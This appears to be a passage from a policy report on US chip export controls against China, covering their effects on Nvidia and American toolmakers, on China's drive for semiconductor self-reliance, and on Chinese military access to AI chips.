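In the CSIS debate *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a defender of the controls debates one of the study's coauthors. The defender accepts that the controls reduce profits but argues that the relative position of American firms matters more. Like McGuire, the defender worries most that foreign competitors will take over the sales. The study gives this worry some support, since it found that suppliers in allied countries sold more after a listing. Those findings are at least as strong a reason to get allies to adopt the same controls as to drop the controls.

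Nvidia's filings show large losses on particular chips during a period of rapid growth. After BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. In the next quarter, H20 sales fell by $4 billion and none went to China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, and its revenue from data-center processors was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

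Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia might have sold much more in China without the controls, although until recently it often had more orders than it could fill. The controls have so far slowed Nvidia's growth in China but have not visibly limited its ability to develop new chips.

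American toolmakers expected to lose a lot of revenue, but at first they mostly did not. In October 2022 Lam Research told investors that the new rules would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26 percent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2023 to 42 percent a year later. At Applied Materials, the share rose from 27 to 37 percent between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. Chinese factories were buying large amounts of equipment for older chips, which the rules mostly allowed, and some were stockpiling.

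That demand has since weakened, and China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell back to 30 percent in fiscal 2025. Before BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, the company estimated that the rule would cost it about $600 million in fiscal 2026, or about 2 percent of its annual revenue. Toolmakers may lose more in the future than they have so far, because Chinese factories that have learned to use Chinese machines may not return to American suppliers.

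### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2018, although critics say that American restrictions pushed it to do so. A 2006 science plan led to a national program for chipmaking equipment. In 2014 the government issued guidelines for the industry and set up an investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. The *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set a target of making 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei founded its chip-design company, HiSilicon, in 2004, and CXMT dates from 2016.

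But these policies had achieved little by 2020. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 16 percent of the chips the country used that year, and that Chinese-owned companies made only 6 percent. Subsidies could pay for factories, but Chinese phone makers and chip factories had little reason to choose a worse local product when they could buy a better foreign one. The restrictions changed that, as the switch to Chinese suppliers in the New York Fed study shows.

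Supercomputers are an early example of both causes. BIS listed China's military university and stopped Intel from supplying its Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The university then replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with chips of its own design, which is evidence for the critics. The year after the listing, China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, with Chinese processors. This is weaker evidence, because an earlier Sunway machine had already used Chinese processors in 2011.

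The growth of Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, offers another test. If the October 2022 rules had greatly accelerated self-reliance, Naura should have started growing faster. Its annual reports show the following:

| Period | Revenue at start and end (billions of yuan) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 1.6 to 3.3 | 43% |
| 2018–2022 | 3.3 to 14.7 | 45% |
| 2022–2024 | 14.7 to 29.8 | 43% |

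Naura's growth rate hardly changed. Critics could reply that companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, so the restrictions may have kept Naura's growth from slowing. The numbers are consistent with that explanation too, but they do not support the stronger claim that the controls created the industry.

China would probably pursue self-reliance even if the United States dropped its restrictions. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged or limited purchases. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that China was pursuing a "full-stack approach" to AI, from chips to applications (Chan 2026).

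The controls give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers but deny them the memory, machines and foreign factories they need to supply those customers. Through 2026 the second effect has been much stronger for AI chips, since Huawei can sell everything it makes but cannot make enough to meet demand. That effect could weaken in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers learn to replace the foreign machines.

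### Military use

There is little public evidence on the controls' military aim. *Silicon Twist* (CSET, 2022) searched Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The records show that the military wanted American chips and could get them before the technology controls began, but 97 chips is a tiny sample, and the military keeps most of its purchases secret.

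Later reports found that some sales continued. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, even though BIS had listed it in 1997. In January 2024 Reuters described public tenders in which Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities bought Nvidia chips after the October 2022 rule. Most of the purchases were small. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which BIS had also listed, bought six A100s in May 2023.

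These cases show that goods get through both kinds of restriction, especially in small orders, but they cannot show how many purchases the restrictions prevented. The US government has not published evidence that the restrictions delayed a particular Chinese weapon or made it work less well, though it may have such evidence from intelligence sources.

A chip shortage is unlikely to deprive China's military of computing power if Beijing gives it priority. A weapons laboratory that needed 5,000 Ascend chips would take a third of one percent of Huawei's 2026 output. The restrictions could still make the laboratory's work slower and more expensive, because it would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips or buy through smugglers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its computing power without better information about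 customers, of the kind data centers could collect. The remote-access rule may provide some of that information for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but not for chips inside China, where a military laboratory would be more likely to work.
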